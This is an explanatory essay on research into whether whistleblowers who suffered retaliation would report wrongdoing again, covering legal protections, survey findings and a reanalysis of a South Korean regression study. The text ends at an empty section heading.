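# Reporting wrongdoing again after retaliation: what whistleblower research shows about harm and legal protection, and how far it applies to AI developers under nondisclosure agreements

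## What does it mean to report wrongdoing again?

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation by a current or former member to someone able to act on it. This definition goes back to Near and Miceli (1985), and researchers still commonly use it, according to *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 studies of what follows a report. Researchers have also asked whether people whose employers punished them for reporting would do it again, and the answer depends a good deal on what "again" means.

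Suppose a quality inspector at a meat-packing plant finds workers relabelling chicken that has passed its use-by date. If she tells the plant manager, she is a whistleblower. A customer who complains after falling ill is not, nor is a packer who complains about his own pay. *Checkmate to Corruption* (Vandekerckhove, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), a report for a federation of public-service unions, reserves the word for people who have a working relationship with the organisation and a concern that reaches beyond themselves. Such people have inside knowledge and depend on the organisation they are reporting. They need not be ordinary employees. Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency, worked for one of its contractors.

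The inspector's report to the plant manager is internal, while a report to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public would be external. External reports are rare. Vandekerckhove and colleagues cite research from Australia, the United States and Norway in which fewer than 10% of whistleblowers went outside their own organisation. Researchers also differ on how little counts as a report. In Norway, telling one's supervisor is enough. Scholars there call this "weak" whistleblowing and reserve "strong" for a report that goes further up the organisation.

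Retaliation is harm done to a person because they reported (British sources call it detriment). Here the plant manager moves the inspector to night shifts, her colleagues stop talking to her, and after six months he dismisses her. Vandekerckhove and colleagues describe a survey of more than 10,000 workers in 13 countries. In that survey, 33% had seen misconduct, 59% of those had reported it, and 36% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation, which is about 7% of all workers surveyed. Estimates vary greatly depending on who is surveyed. Of 92 whistleblowers in a survey by Kenny and Fotaki, which Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 63% had been dismissed. People who answer a survey about whistleblowing have probably fared worse than the average employee who once mentioned a problem to a manager.

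Edirisinghe and colleagues report that some researchers measure retaliation by going through a list of 24 possible forms, while others ask a single yes-or-no question. A separate measure, perceived harm, is the whistleblower's own rating of how badly reporting hurt them. For example, two inspectors whose manager moves them to night shifts can rate the same treatment quite differently.

### Escalation and new reports

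The plant manager does nothing about the labels, so the inspector writes to head office and then to the food-safety regulator. This is escalation, because she is taking the same concern to further recipients. Two years later, she works at a bakery and finds that someone has removed the safety guard from a dough mixer. Reporting that would be a new report, about a different wrong on a later occasion, and she would make it knowing how the last one harmed her.

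Escalation is an ordinary part of whistleblowing. Callers to a British advice line, for example, had often raised their concern more than once. The Council of Europe recommends that countries plan for escalation, so that whistleblowers normally start with the organisation itself, go to a regulator if the organisation fails to act, and go to the media if the regulator fails too.

The two kinds of repeat reporting are not always easy to separate, because people tend to add to a report when they escalate it. By the time the inspector reaches the regulator, she is describing both the relabelling and the manager's failure to stop it. In a real case from 2001, the head of internal audit at the bank AIB reported that branches had wrongly billed business clients for €65 million. Three months later the bank had refunded nobody, and management was planning a restructuring that would downgrade his department.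 He wrote again, this time to the chairman as well as to senior management. He repeated his complaint about the clients' money and added something close to a new report, a warning that a weakened audit department would breach banking guidelines. The bank then removed him from his post, and a regulator eventually ordered the refunds.

Complaints about the retaliation itself are harder to classify. Under the US Civil Rights Act, a person who has filed a discrimination complaint may file a second one if the employer retaliates. But a survey definition that Bjørkelo and Bye reproduce in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, a handbook chapter on methods, excludes reporting one's own exposure to workplace bullying from whistleblowing. One study might therefore count the inspector's complaint about her colleagues' treatment of her as a second report, while another might not count it. It seems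 best to keep such complaints separate from both escalation and new reports.

The distinction matters because harm could plausibly push the two in opposite directions. Harm could make escalation more likely because, after her dismissal, the inspector has less to lose by going to the regulator and good evidence that the manager will never fix the labels. She may also be angry, and an outside body may be her best hope of getting her job back. Vandekerckhove and colleagues cite interviews with 200 American whistleblowers that fit this account. Most had gone to their line manager and then to senior management, each time expecting the recipient to step in, and they considered outside authorities only after both attempts. They had almost never foreseen the consequences. The interviewers concluded that a concerned employee became a "persistent resister" mainly because management tried to discredit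 or punish them.

Few of these pressures are present at the bakery. The inspector has a job to lose again, no quarrel with her new manager, and no old injustice to put right. But she has reported before. In the model that researchers in this field use most, whistleblowers end the process by judging how things turned out, and that judgment shapes what they do afterwards. She may have learned that reporting harms the person who does it, that it is futile, in the sense that it changes nothing, or both. She would have learned only the first if the plant dismissed her but the regulator stopped the relabelling, and only the second if the plant left her alone and went on relabelling.

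Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, wrote the legal section of *Checkmate to Corruption*. He argues that the belief that nothing will change deters would-be whistleblowers more than fear of retaliation does. He says studies consistently confirm this, though he names none at that point. If he is right, a study that measures only harm will miss much of what determines whether someone reports again.

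Harm can also reduce new reports without making people less willing to report. An inspector who cannot find work in the food industry and ends up driving a taxi may be as willing as ever to report an unguarded dough mixer, but she will rarely see one.

A single count of "repeat reports" could therefore be badly misleading. If retaliation leads some people to escalate and deters others from making any new report, the two effects may cancel out in the total, and harm will appear not to matter even though it affected both groups.

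### What formal protection can offer

A formal protection system consists of the laws, agencies, courts and remedies meant to prevent retaliation or make up for it. Its main elements act at different times.

| Protection | What it would mean for the inspector | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The regulator keeps her name from the plant | Before harm |
| Ban on retaliation | The law forbids the plant to punish her for reporting | Before harm, as a deterrent; she can enforce it only afterwards |
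| Interim relief | A court orders the plant to keep her in her job until it has decided the case | After the first harm, before it gets worse |
| Reinstatement | The plant must give her the job back | After harm |
| Compensation | The plant pays for lost wages, legal costs and distress | After harm |
| Penalties | A court or agency fines the plant or the manager | After harm, though the prospect may deter earlier |

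Confidentiality is the only protection here that can work even if the employer doesn't comply, since a manager who doesn't know who reported cannot easily single her out. But it is easily lost, for example when only one inspector checks the labels on the night shift and the manager can guess who reported.

Devine puts great weight on interim relief because cases take a long time. An employer who expects to lose still gains by delay if the whistleblower has no income, and she may be ruined before she wins. If the law merely cancels her dismissal, she still has the legal bills and a damaged reputation, so she can, as Devine puts it, "lose by winning". The European Union's rules warn against treating money as an alternative to reinstatement, because large organisations could then pay to get rid of whistleblowers. Every remedy that a court must order also depends on the burden of proof. Devine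 prefers a rule that once the inspector shows her report played some part in the dismissal, the plant has to prove that it had innocent reasons.

Legislators have been more willing to repair harm than to stop it early. *Checkmate to Corruption* includes a chart that scores the laws of 31 countries, as they stood in 2016, on a three-point scale. The worst score means that the law left the matter out, treated it too vaguely, or made things worse. Only Japan received that score for final relief, such as reinstatement and compensation, while 15 countries received it for interim relief. South Korea received the best score on both. The chart does not measure how individual whistleblowers fared under these laws.

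Researchers try to measure that second matter as satisfaction with protection, a whistleblower's own judgment of how well the system served them. Satisfaction doesn't always fall as perceived harm rises. If a court gives the inspector her job back with full pay after a miserable year, she may report severe harm and high satisfaction. If the regulator keeps her name secret and nothing happens to her, she may have little to say about the system. Most of the remedies in the table reach only people who have already suffered, so the two ratings are likely to be hard to separate in any survey.

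Contracts can conflict with these protections. A nondisclosure agreement forbids a person to share confidential information, such as the plant's recipes or, on a broad reading, its labelling records. A nondisparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the other party, even with information that is already public. Both kinds of agreement matter for people who build AI systems.

### Stated willingness and behaviour

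Suppose a researcher phones the inspector a year after her dismissal and asks whether she would do the same again. Her answer measures her willingness to report again, which is a stated intention about what she would do in the same or a similar situation. The question prompts her to reconsider her decision about the chicken, without having to decide what to do about the dough mixer when she has a new employer and a mortgage. If she says yes, she may be predicting what she would do, or she may mean that she was right.

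To observe her behaviour instead, the researcher would have to follow her until she encountered wrongdoing again, and then find out what she did. This is difficult because managers are reluctant to let researchers study wrongdoing in their organisations, and whistleblowers outside the famous scandals are hard to find, as Oelrich explains in *Intention without action?* (2021). Oelrich notes that Park and Lewis needed four years to identify and contact the 127 whistleblowers in their survey.

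Second occasions to report are even rarer. At the rates found in the 13-country survey, about 1,950 of every 10,000 workers report misconduct, and about 700 of those suffer retaliation. If one in ten of the 700 reported outside the organisation, that leaves 70. If a third of the 70 then see fresh misconduct, the same share as among all workers in the survey, about 23 people have to decide whether to report again. This rough estimate assumes that the rates are independent, which they surely are not, and that the researcher can find all 70 again.

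Few studies have followed whistleblowers over time. Of the 34 studies in the review by Edirisinghe and colleagues, 30 collected their data at a single point in time. Of the four that covered a longer period, two tracked what happened to companies, one used two rounds of a survey of American federal employees, and one interviewed seven whistleblowers a second time. The review included only journals on a list of approved business titles, so it may have missed work published elsewhere, but it would have to have missed many longer studies to change this pattern.

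People's intention to report wrongdoing may not predict whether they report it. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people and found that the factors associated with intending to report differ from those associated with reporting. They found only two studies that linked the same people's intentions to their actions, and in that limited evidence the two appeared unrelated. In 2012, Bjørkelo and Bye searched for later studies that cited this work. Of the 40 they found, 15 measured intentions, 8 measured actual reporting, and none linked the two.

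Part of the mismatch may come from when researchers ask about retaliation. In the pooled data, the threat of retaliation lowers people's intention to report but has no relation to whether they did. Bjørkelo and Bye point out that researchers who use hypothetical cases usually measure such fears before the decision, whereas researchers in real workplaces measure them after it. In Miceli and Near's survey of American federal employees, people who had reported externally expected retaliation more than any other group, including those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. They may have expected it before they reported or come to expect it as a result of reporting, and researchers can't tell which from a questionnaire filled in afterwards. The same problem arises when researchers ask whistleblowers, in a single survey, how badly they were hurt and whether they would report again.

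Oelrich is more optimistic about intentions. Using a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia, Oelrich compared hypothetical decisions with real ones in a single study, which removes some of the noise from pooling different designs. The same factors mattered in both, but employees facing a hypothetical case underestimated how much retaliation would affect them. This suggests that stated intentions indicate fairly well which factors matter, but not how strongly. Oelrich attributes this to people misjudging obstacles they have not faced. A whistleblower whose employer has already punished her should therefore misjudge them less, but that is an extrapolation, because the survey did not compare first reports with second ones.

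## How many whistleblowers say they would do it again, and why so many?

Most whistleblowers who have been asked and answered say they would report again, and in two older studies about 80% said so. These are only stated intentions, but they are still surprising, because many of these people had lost jobs, money and friends over their first report. If retaliation deters people from reporting, we would expect them to be the least willing to do it again.

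### What the surveys found

In Soeken and Soeken's (1987) survey of 233 whistleblowers, 54% said they were "extremely likely" to report again, 16% said "not at all", and the remaining 30% presumably gave an answer in between. Don Soeken later said that "virtually all would do it again" (quoted in Brunwasser, 2014), which is hard to reconcile with the 16% who ruled it out. He describes the average respondent as a 47-year-old family man who had been in his job for seven years before he reported. One in five respondents had no job, and a quarter said the worst result of reporting was the financial burden on their families.

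Jos, Tompkins and Hays (1989) studied 161 whistleblowers, most of them government employees. About 80% said they would do it again in similar circumstances, and Holden (1996) reported roughly the same share. The gap between 80% and the Soekens' 54% may have more to do with the answer choices than with differences between the people surveyed. If the Soekens had asked for a yes or no, and about 60 of the 70 people who chose a middle answer had said yes, their figure would also have been 80%.

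A 1995 survey for the US Office of Research Integrity covered people who had reported misconduct in science. Employers had dismissed 12% of them and declined to renew the contracts of 12%. Four in ten had faced counter-allegations and a quarter said that colleagues had ostracised them, but 31% reported no bad effects. *Whistleblowing in Science*, a later review, puts the share who escape harm at between a third and 40%. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Topics*, a teaching guide on research ethics, fewer than 18% of those whose careers had suffered most were unwilling to come forward again. This is probably the most useful figure, because it covers only people who had been badly harmed for reporting, though some of the others in that group may have been undecided rather than willing.

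Interviews cover far fewer people but give more detail about what they meant. For *Resilience and Whistleblowers*, Uys and Smit interviewed 18 South African whistleblowers for one to two hours each. All 18 described victimisation by their employers and co-workers. Most had left the organisation, and only three had found other jobs in the same field. When asked whether they would do it again, all 18 said they would not hesitate to disclose irregularities but would go about it differently, several of them anonymously.

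In *Retaliation for Whistleblowing*, Lewis interviewed 11 people in the United States, Britain and Ireland who had gone back to work after retaliation. Some had returned to an employer that had dismissed them, and others had moved to a different post. Lewis mainly wanted to know whether such returns can succeed. Six people said their return had succeeded and three said it had failed, including one who said both. The rest were unsure. People whose return went badly were not always less willing to report again. Two of the three who called their return a failure said they would disclose again in similar circumstances, while a nurse who called hers a success was among the most reluctant.

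Other whistleblowers regretted reporting. After a law enforcement agent in Lewis's study reported bribery and fraud, his employer gave him menial office work and turned down hundreds of his applications for promotion. Part of him thought he had done the right thing, but given his losses and the effect on his family, he said, "it wasn't really worth it". In interviews with nurses, Jackson and colleagues (2010) found whistleblowers who would never speak up again. They could no longer work in their profession and did not think reporting was worth that loss.

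### What people mean when they say yes

The reluctant nurse in Lewis's study shows how much depends on wording. She had raised concerns about understaffing and patient care. Over the next six and a half years, her employer moved her nine times, and she developed anxiety and depression that she believed had at one point threatened her life. Lewis writes in the main text that she hoped never to be in the same situation again, but in an endnote he writes that she insisted she would not do it again. These claims differ because a person can dread a situation and still act when it comes. The nurse also said that nurses should raise concerns about patient safety, so if a survey had asked whether she would do it again, she could honestly have answered yes or no.

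A yes-or-no survey would have counted all 18 South African whistleblowers as willing to report again, which would overstate what they said in the interviews. Someone who would report again, but anonymously this time, has learned from the retaliation to hide her name and is not agreeing to go through the same thing again.

People can also stand by a report and regret what it did to others. André, a senior accounting executive whom Uys and Smit interviewed, disclosed financial irregularities that led to the liquidation of his company. Four factories closed and 700 people lost their jobs. He doubted himself at first, then concluded that he was "only the messenger". Vicky Johnson, a legal adviser to a city council, exposed a mayor's dishonesty over the renaming of streets. She later wrote of her "deep sense of ambiguity", because she had betrayed someone who trusted her. She often thought about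 how she could have handled the matter differently, but both she and André count as people who would disclose again.

If "yes" can mean "I was right", "I would do it, but more carefully" or "I would accept the same treatment again", 80% probably overestimates the share who mean the last. It is hard to say by how much, because none of these researchers separated the three meanings.

### What the first report cost

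A whistleblower's claim that they would report again means more when they have a clear idea of the losses involved. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell tried to measure those losses in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* by surveying 92 whistleblowers, mostly American and British, who were no longer in the role from which they had reported.

Kenny and colleagues found that respondents had lost about £217,000 on average since reporting, counting lost income, legal bills, medical care and retraining. Of the 60 people who gave their earnings before and after reporting, 40 earned less afterwards and 11 earned more. Those who had been out of work had gone without a job for an average of three and a half years. Of the 40 who estimated their legal costs, 10 had spent more than £100,000. Of the 61 who estimated the hours they had spent on their case, 24 put the total above 1,000, which is over six months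 of full-time work.

Two thirds said their mental health had worsened, and about as many said the same of their physical health. In interviews, people often spoke most about their families. One man, whom Kenny and colleagues call Morris, said people can withstand losing their own jobs, but watching their children suffer for it is harder.

Most whistleblowers did not expect retaliation. The South Africans, for example, largely thought that they were doing what their employers expected of them. A first report made in the belief that it is safe is little evidence of whether someone would accept serious harm in order to report. When a researcher later asks whether they would do it again, many whistleblowers are considering that harm for the first time, and they can answer yes without having to suffer it again.

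### Four possible explanations

At least four reasons might explain why so many whistleblowers say they would do it again. They could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Who should be most willing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | People who reported on principle, however badly it went | Principled people who refuse once they have suffered |
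| Selection | People whom researchers find through support groups and newspapers | Equally high figures among everyone who reported to a given agency |
| Self-justification | People who paid the highest price | Equally firm answers from people who paid nothing |
| Little left to lose | People who have retired or lost their careers | Refusals from people who have lost their careers |

#### Selection

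Nobody has a list of all whistleblowers, so researchers look for them where they can. Rothschild and Miethe's study of 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept silent is a clear example. *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (Down To Earth, 2005) describes how one of the researchers found them. *Parade*, an American magazine, had printed a short article on whistleblowers that included a free phone number for a support service in Maryland. The man who ran the service had received nearly 1,000 calls, and he shared the callers' numbers with her. Every caller agreed to talk once reassured that the researchers really worked for a university.

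A high response rate does not make up for a selective list. Nobody refused the survey, but everyone on its list had once phoned for help, so it would have missed whistleblowers who had quietly given up or put the matter behind them. In South Korea, researchers received answers from 127 of the 143 whistleblowers they contacted, but they had started from names in newspapers. Uys and Smit also found most of their interviewees through news stories. The Government Accountability Project put Lewis in touch with six of his 11 participants, and Kenny and colleagues started with advocacy groups and then followed personal contacts.

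To see how much this could distort the results, suppose that in an invented group of 300 whistleblowers, 200 would report again and 100 would not. The 100 who would not would rather forget the affair, so they answer surveys half as often as the others.

| Invented example | Would report again | Would not | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All whistleblowers | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Proportion who answer the survey | 60% | 30% | |
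| Answers the researcher receives | 120 | 30 | 80% |

The researcher observes 80%, but the true share is 67%. More generally, if *p* is the observed share and *r* is the response rate of reluctant people divided by that of willing people, the true share is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.8, the true share falls to 50% only if reluctant people answer a quarter as often as willing ones. So a plausible amount of selection could turn a large majority into a modest one, but only very strong selection would eliminate it. If reluctant people answered half as often as willing ones, the Soekens' 16% who said "not at all" would rise to about 28%.

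However, *r* might also be greater than one, because support services attract people in trouble, who may be more likely than others to regret reporting. If reluctant whistleblowers answered twice as often as willing ones, an observed 80% would mean a true share of 89%. Lewis expected to miss people whose return to work was going well, because they had no reason to talk about it, and people whose return had gone badly, because they might not want to revisit it.

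Samples from support services include an unusually high share of whistleblowers who were harmed. In Rothschild and Miethe's study, 69% of the internal whistleblowers and 84% of the external ones had lost their jobs through dismissal, forced resignation or forced retirement. In the 13-country survey, only 36% of those who reported misconduct had suffered retaliation of any kind. Most whistleblower research includes few people from the majority who suffered no retaliation. They would probably say that they would report again, so 80% could easily be too low for whistleblowers as a whole.

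For people who have suffered retaliation, the bias more likely inflates the share who say they would report again, because the people missing from that group are those who suffered, regretted reporting and stopped talking about it. The 1995 survey of scientists is somewhat reassuring. Nearly a third of its respondents had escaped harm, so it did not cover only people seeking help, and still fewer than 18% of the worst-hit said they would not come forward again. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain the high figures, but for people who suffered retaliation it may well explain some of the excess over two thirds.

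#### Having little left to lose

Retired whistleblowers can say they would do it again without risking their careers. Four of Lewis's 11 interviewees had retired and one was unemployed, and many people in the larger surveys had already lost their careers.

This is probably the weakest of the four explanations. Researchers usually ask people to imagine themselves back in the original situation, where they still have the job. Many respondents also had years of work ahead of them; the average age in the Soekens' survey was 47. Jackson and colleagues' findings point the opposite way, because in their study losing a profession was the reason for never speaking up again.

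The explanation also depends on a career being the main thing people have to lose, but Lewis's interviewees explained their doubts by talking about their families and their health. The nurse still had her job, four years before retirement, and described her life as nearly back to normal. She had a lot to lose, so her reluctance fits the explanation. But the law enforcement agent had already taken early retirement on health grounds, and he still thought his report had not really been worth it.

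The explanation works better for escalation, and some respondents may have had that in mind when they said they would do it again.

#### Moral conviction

The most natural explanation is that whistleblowers report because they think it is right, and that what happens to them afterwards doesn't change whether it was right. Someone who thinks this way can find reporting dreadful and still say she would do it again.

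When asked about personal benefits, 71% of respondents to Kenny and colleagues' survey said that reporting had brought them peace of mind. But 66% said their mental health had declined, so at least 37% must have reported both. Yvonne, who reported irregularities in research funds at a South African university, told Uys and Smit that she had a clear conscience and could live with herself. One of Lewis's interviewees, whose employer had given her a six-month contract and then let it lapse, was glad she had held on to her principles.

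Lewis had "no hesitation in concluding" that all 11 had acted out of personal morality or altruism, but this was his impression from the interviews. Seven of the 11 worked in patient care or law enforcement, where the law required them to report. A strong professional duty could lead them to give the same answers as strong personal conviction would, and their willingness to report again might disappear if they moved to a job without that duty.

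People may also say they would report again because they think their report did some good. In Kenny and colleagues' survey, 62% said they had raised awareness of the problem and 26% said they had improved public safety. Only 11% saw no benefit to society, and some of them commented that the wrongdoing had not stopped. A counsellor in Lewis's study, who had reported poor patient care, said the report had saved lives. Such people might reasonably say yes even after weighing the harm they suffered, without needing unusual moral courage. Researchers who ask about willingness without asking whether the wrongdoing stopped cannot distinguish conviction from a belief that reporting works.

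#### Self-justification

People who have suffered greatly for a choice have a strong motive to believe it was right, since otherwise they suffered for nothing. If this motive affects whistleblowers' answers, retaliation could raise the share who say they would report again, at least among those who can no longer undo their decision.

Some of the South African interviews fit this account fairly well. All 18 people had questioned whether reporting was worth the strain, and all ended up convinced that they had done the honourable thing. André's path from self-doubt to "only the messenger" is one example. Max, who had challenged a minister over the appointment of liquidators, decided that God was preparing him for something bigger. Uys and Smit describe this as resilience, drawing on Aaron Antonovsky's argument that people cope better with stress when they find their lives understandable, manageable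 and meaningful. But someone who had talked herself into thinking the disaster was worthwhile would tell an interviewer much the same story as someone who had found meaning in it.

Moral conviction and self-justification are very hard to tell apart. Researchers could test whether people who reported for moral reasons are more willing to report again than people who reported out of anger or calculation. But they normally ask about motives after the retaliation, when someone who needs to believe that her sacrifice was worthwhile may also remember her motives as nobler than they were. Self-justification could then produce the same link between moral motives and willingness to report again that researchers would take as evidence of conviction.

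Comparing people by how much they suffered is a more promising way to distinguish the two explanations. As harm increases, willingness to report again should stay about the same if the simplest version of moral conviction is right, and rise if self-justification is. But harm can also discourage people, so a flat result could mean that harm had no effect or that two opposing effects cancelled out. The scientists' survey shows that most people remain open to reporting even after severe harm, as we would expect under either explanation.

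### Alford's broken lives

C. Fred Alford, a professor of government at the University of Maryland, gave a much bleaker account, based on his interviews, in *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power* (2001). One reviewer, David Rouse, wrote that the people in the book often admit that they would not do it again, which is hard to reconcile with the surveys. A sceptic can also use Alford's account to question the people who say they would.

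One of the four themes that Uys and Smit describe in the stories Alford heard is what he calls the "choiceless choice". Whistleblowers generally felt compelled to report to stay true to their beliefs. If so, asking whether they would do it again means asking them to reconsider something that never felt like a decision. Their yes may just mean that they would still be the same people. It is weak evidence of what they would do with a new employer and a family to support, because they are not weighing anything when they answer.

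The second theme is that most of the whistleblowers were stuck in what Alford calls "static time". They described an endless series of events and could not end the story, because they would then have to face what it meant. Admitting "I would not do it again" would end it in the worst way, by accepting that the suffering had achieved nothing. On this view, the people with the most damaged lives would find it hardest to say no, and a survey in which 80% say yes might be measuring damage as much as resolve. This would also explain why Alford heard so many admissions of regret, since people may say things in a long conversation that they would not tick on a form.

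Uys and Smit reject the idea of static time because the 18 people they interviewed were trying to make sense of what had happened and actively considering how to move on. The interviewees also had plenty of opportunity to express regret. Most spoke at home for an hour or more, and several talked openly about depression, divorce or doubt, yet none said they would keep quiet next time. Long, frank conversations evidently do not always lead to the admissions that Rouse describes.

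Another weakness of the theory is that no survey result could count against it if a yes is a sign of damage and a no is a sign of honesty. To be testable, it needs a further prediction, for example that people become more likely to say no as they recover. In the South African interviews, the five people who came to doubt whether it had all been meaningful were coping worse than the other 13, which is a slight hint of the opposite. But Uys and Smit used those doubts as one of their signs of poor coping, so the comparison is partly circular.

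We can't tell from either set of interviews how common regret is. Rouse says "often" without giving a figure, and 18 people whom researchers found mainly through newspapers may not be typical of whistleblowers. The Soekens' 16% is also weak evidence, but it comes from 233 people, and their sample would have to be very unrepresentative for most whistleblowers to be unwilling to report again.

Alford's point about the choiceless choice is harder to answer because it would hold even if every whistleblower said they would do it again. The South African interviews are consistent with it, since Uys and Smit also found that people felt their values had left them no alternative. Such people may be the most reliable in reporting wrongdoing when they next see it, or they may find that they do have a choice, now that they know how reporting can harm them.

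## Does harm after reporting make people less willing to report again?

Harm after reporting probably makes people less willing to report again, but the effect looks modest. In a South Korean survey of external whistleblowers and an American survey of company employees, people who had suffered more were somewhat less willing to report again. But in both surveys, even those who had suffered were, on average, inclined to report again. The surveys measured stated intentions, and each has flaws that could make the true effect larger or smaller than it appears.

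### The South Korean survey

Heungsik Park and David Lewis published the main study of this question in 2019. They examined why external whistleblowers had reported, and whether their motives and the harm they suffered affected their willingness to report again. They searched newspaper archives for South Koreans who had exposed wrongdoing since 1990 and whose names had become public, and found 157. Civic groups, former colleagues and other whistleblowers helped them contact 143 of them, and 127 returned a questionnaire between December 2013 and January 2017.

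Park and Lewis describe the same 127 people in more detail in *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing* (2018). The group included 109 men and only 18 women. About a third had worked for private companies, and the rest for government agencies, state-owned bodies, schools and universities, the military and the police. Of the 127, 105 had acted alone, and employers had dismissed 81. On average, six years had passed since they reported. Each participant received about $150 for completing three surveys and interviews.

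The questionnaire consisted largely of statements that people rated from 1 ("do not agree at all") to 5 ("completely agree"). Two of the statements measured willingness to report again:

- "If I am in the same situation, I will report wrongdoing again."
- "I do not regret what I did."

Park and Lewis measured perceived harm with a single statement: "I was badly harmed by disclosing wrongdoing within my organization." They also asked how much people had considered moral motives, emotions, and costs and benefits when they decided to report, using three statements for each. The moral statements were about truth, right and wrong, and honour and courage, while the emotional ones covered feelings such as anger and distress. Four other statements measured how much people favoured reform in general.

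Respondents generally said they had acted on principle, had suffered badly for it, and would report again. Willingness to report again averaged 3.89, and harm averaged 4.37. Moral motivation averaged 4.42, well above emotion at 3.13 and cost-benefit thinking at 2.78.

Park and Lewis then used a regression to estimate how willingness to report again changed with each factor while the others stayed fixed. Each extra point of perceived harm was associated with a 0.207-point drop in willingness, and each extra point of moral motivation with a 0.607-point rise. The result for harm only just met the usual standard of significance, a probability below 0.05 of a coefficient at least this large if there were no relationship. The result for moral motivation met a much stricter standard, below 0.001. Emotion, cost-benefit thinking and a preference for reform had no significant effect.

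All the factors together explained about 16% of the variation in whistleblowers' willingness to report again (adjusted R² = 0.157), leaving most of it unexplained.

Park and Lewis write that they controlled for age, sex and education, but they probably left all three out of the final equation. They report an overall F statistic of 5.694. With 127 people and an adjusted R² of 0.157, F should be about 5.69 for a model with five predictors and about 3.93 for one with eight (the five plus these controls). The omission would matter little here because none of the three correlated significantly with willingness.

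### Why harm matters only after adjustment

On its own, harm has almost no relationship with willingness to report again in this survey. The correlation is −0.093, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. If there were no real relationship, a sample of 127 would still show a correlation at least that far from zero about three times in ten. Harm's effect on willingness appears only when moral motivation is held fixed.

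This happens because people with stronger moral motives reported more harm (a correlation of 0.179) and were also more willing to report again (0.377). If harm had no effect of its own, these two links would produce a slight positive correlation between harm and willingness, of about 0.377 × 0.179, or +0.067. The observed correlation is −0.093, so harm must lower willingness by more than the raw correlation suggests.

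With two predictors, the standard formula for the effect of harm, in units of standard deviations, takes the raw correlation, subtracts the part that runs through moral motivation, and rescales the result:

(−0.093 − 0.377 × 0.179) / (1 − 0.179²) ≈ −0.17

The effect in Park and Lewis's full model is −0.168, so adjusting for moral motivation alone reproduces nearly all of it. The other three predictors hardly change it.

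An invented example shows the same pattern with round numbers. Suppose 200 whistleblowers divide evenly into those with moderate and those with severe harm.

| Invented example | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker moral motives | 60 people, average willingness 3.4 | 40 people, average willingness 3.1 |
| Stronger moral motives | 40 people, average willingness 4.4 | 60 people, average willingness 4.1 |
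| Everyone | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Severe harm lowers willingness by 0.3 points both among people with weaker motives and among those with stronger ones. But the overall difference is only 0.1, because more of the severely harmed people had strong motives to begin with.

Whether the adjusted figure is better depends on why people with stronger moral motives reported more harm. For example, they may have refused to back down and so provoked harsher treatment. In that case, their motives came before the harm, and adjusting for them is right.

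However, Park and Lewis asked people about their motives years after they had reported. If suffering leads people to remember their motives as nobler than they were, as the self-justification account suggests, then some of the moral motivation the survey measured is a result of harm. Harm would then lower willingness directly but raise it indirectly, by strengthening people's belief that they had acted on principle. Holding moral motivation fixed removes the indirect effect, so the raw correlation, which is close to zero, would be the better guide to harm's overall effect.

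Some people may also tick high numbers whatever the statement. Agreement counted as a higher score on every statement, so this habit would make harm and willingness appear to rise together and hide a real negative effect. The habit cannot be very strong in this survey, because harm had almost no correlation with emotion (0.020) or cost-benefit thinking (−0.072), which people rated in the same way.

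To choose between these accounts, researchers would need to know what people's motives were before the retaliation began. Until they do, the raw correlation deserves as much attention as the published coefficient.

### How large the effect is

Even if we accept the adjusted figure, it implies a fairly small difference. Park and Lewis published the full equation, so we can calculate what it predicts for a whistleblower who is average in everything except harm.

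| | Average score | Coefficient | Contribution to willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 0.933 |
| Moral motivation | 4.42 | 0.607 | 2.683 |
| Cost-benefit thinking | 2.78 | 0.058 | 0.161 |
| Emotion | 3.13 | −0.072 | −0.225 |
| Preference for reform | 4.29 | 0.291 | 1.248 |
| Total before harm | | | 4.800 |

We then subtract 0.207 for each point of harm. Predicted willingness is about 4.6 for someone with the lowest harm score, 1, and about 3.8 for someone with the highest, 5. Both are well above the midpoint of 3.

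Park and Lewis's equation predicts that the most badly harmed whistleblowers will be less sure than others, but will still agree on average that they would report again and don't regret what they did. It does not support the claim in their discussion that whistleblowers who were seriously damaged "would never raise concerns again".

The coefficient is imprecise, but the claim fails even at the steepest slope in its 95% confidence interval, which runs from roughly −0.41 to almost zero. At that slope, the gap in predicted willingness between people with the lowest and highest harm scores would double to about 1.6 points. But the average harm score was already 4.37, so someone at 5 is only 0.63 points above average, and their predicted willingness would be about 3.6, compared with 3.9 for someone at the average.

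These predictions are averages, and a typical person's willingness differed from them by about 1.1 points, more than the whole predicted gap between the least and the most harmed. So some badly harmed people in the survey must have been unwilling to report again, and some lightly harmed people may have been too. Jackson and colleagues' nurses, who said they would never speak up again, fit these results but would be in the minority.

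Moral motivation made more difference than harm to whistleblowers' willingness to report again. Predicted willingness is about 0.4 points higher for a whistleblower one standard deviation above the average on moral motivation, while one standard deviation more harm lowers it by 0.2 points. Some of the 0.4 may come from the wording, because saying that you reported because it was right is close to saying that you don't regret it.

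Park and Lewis expected people who had reported out of anger or calculation to give up once they had been hurt, and people with moral motives to carry on. They could not test this with their equation, in which each extra point of harm lowers everyone's willingness to report again by the same amount. To test it, they would have had to estimate the effect of harm separately for people with strong and weak moral motives.

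### Problems with the harm scores

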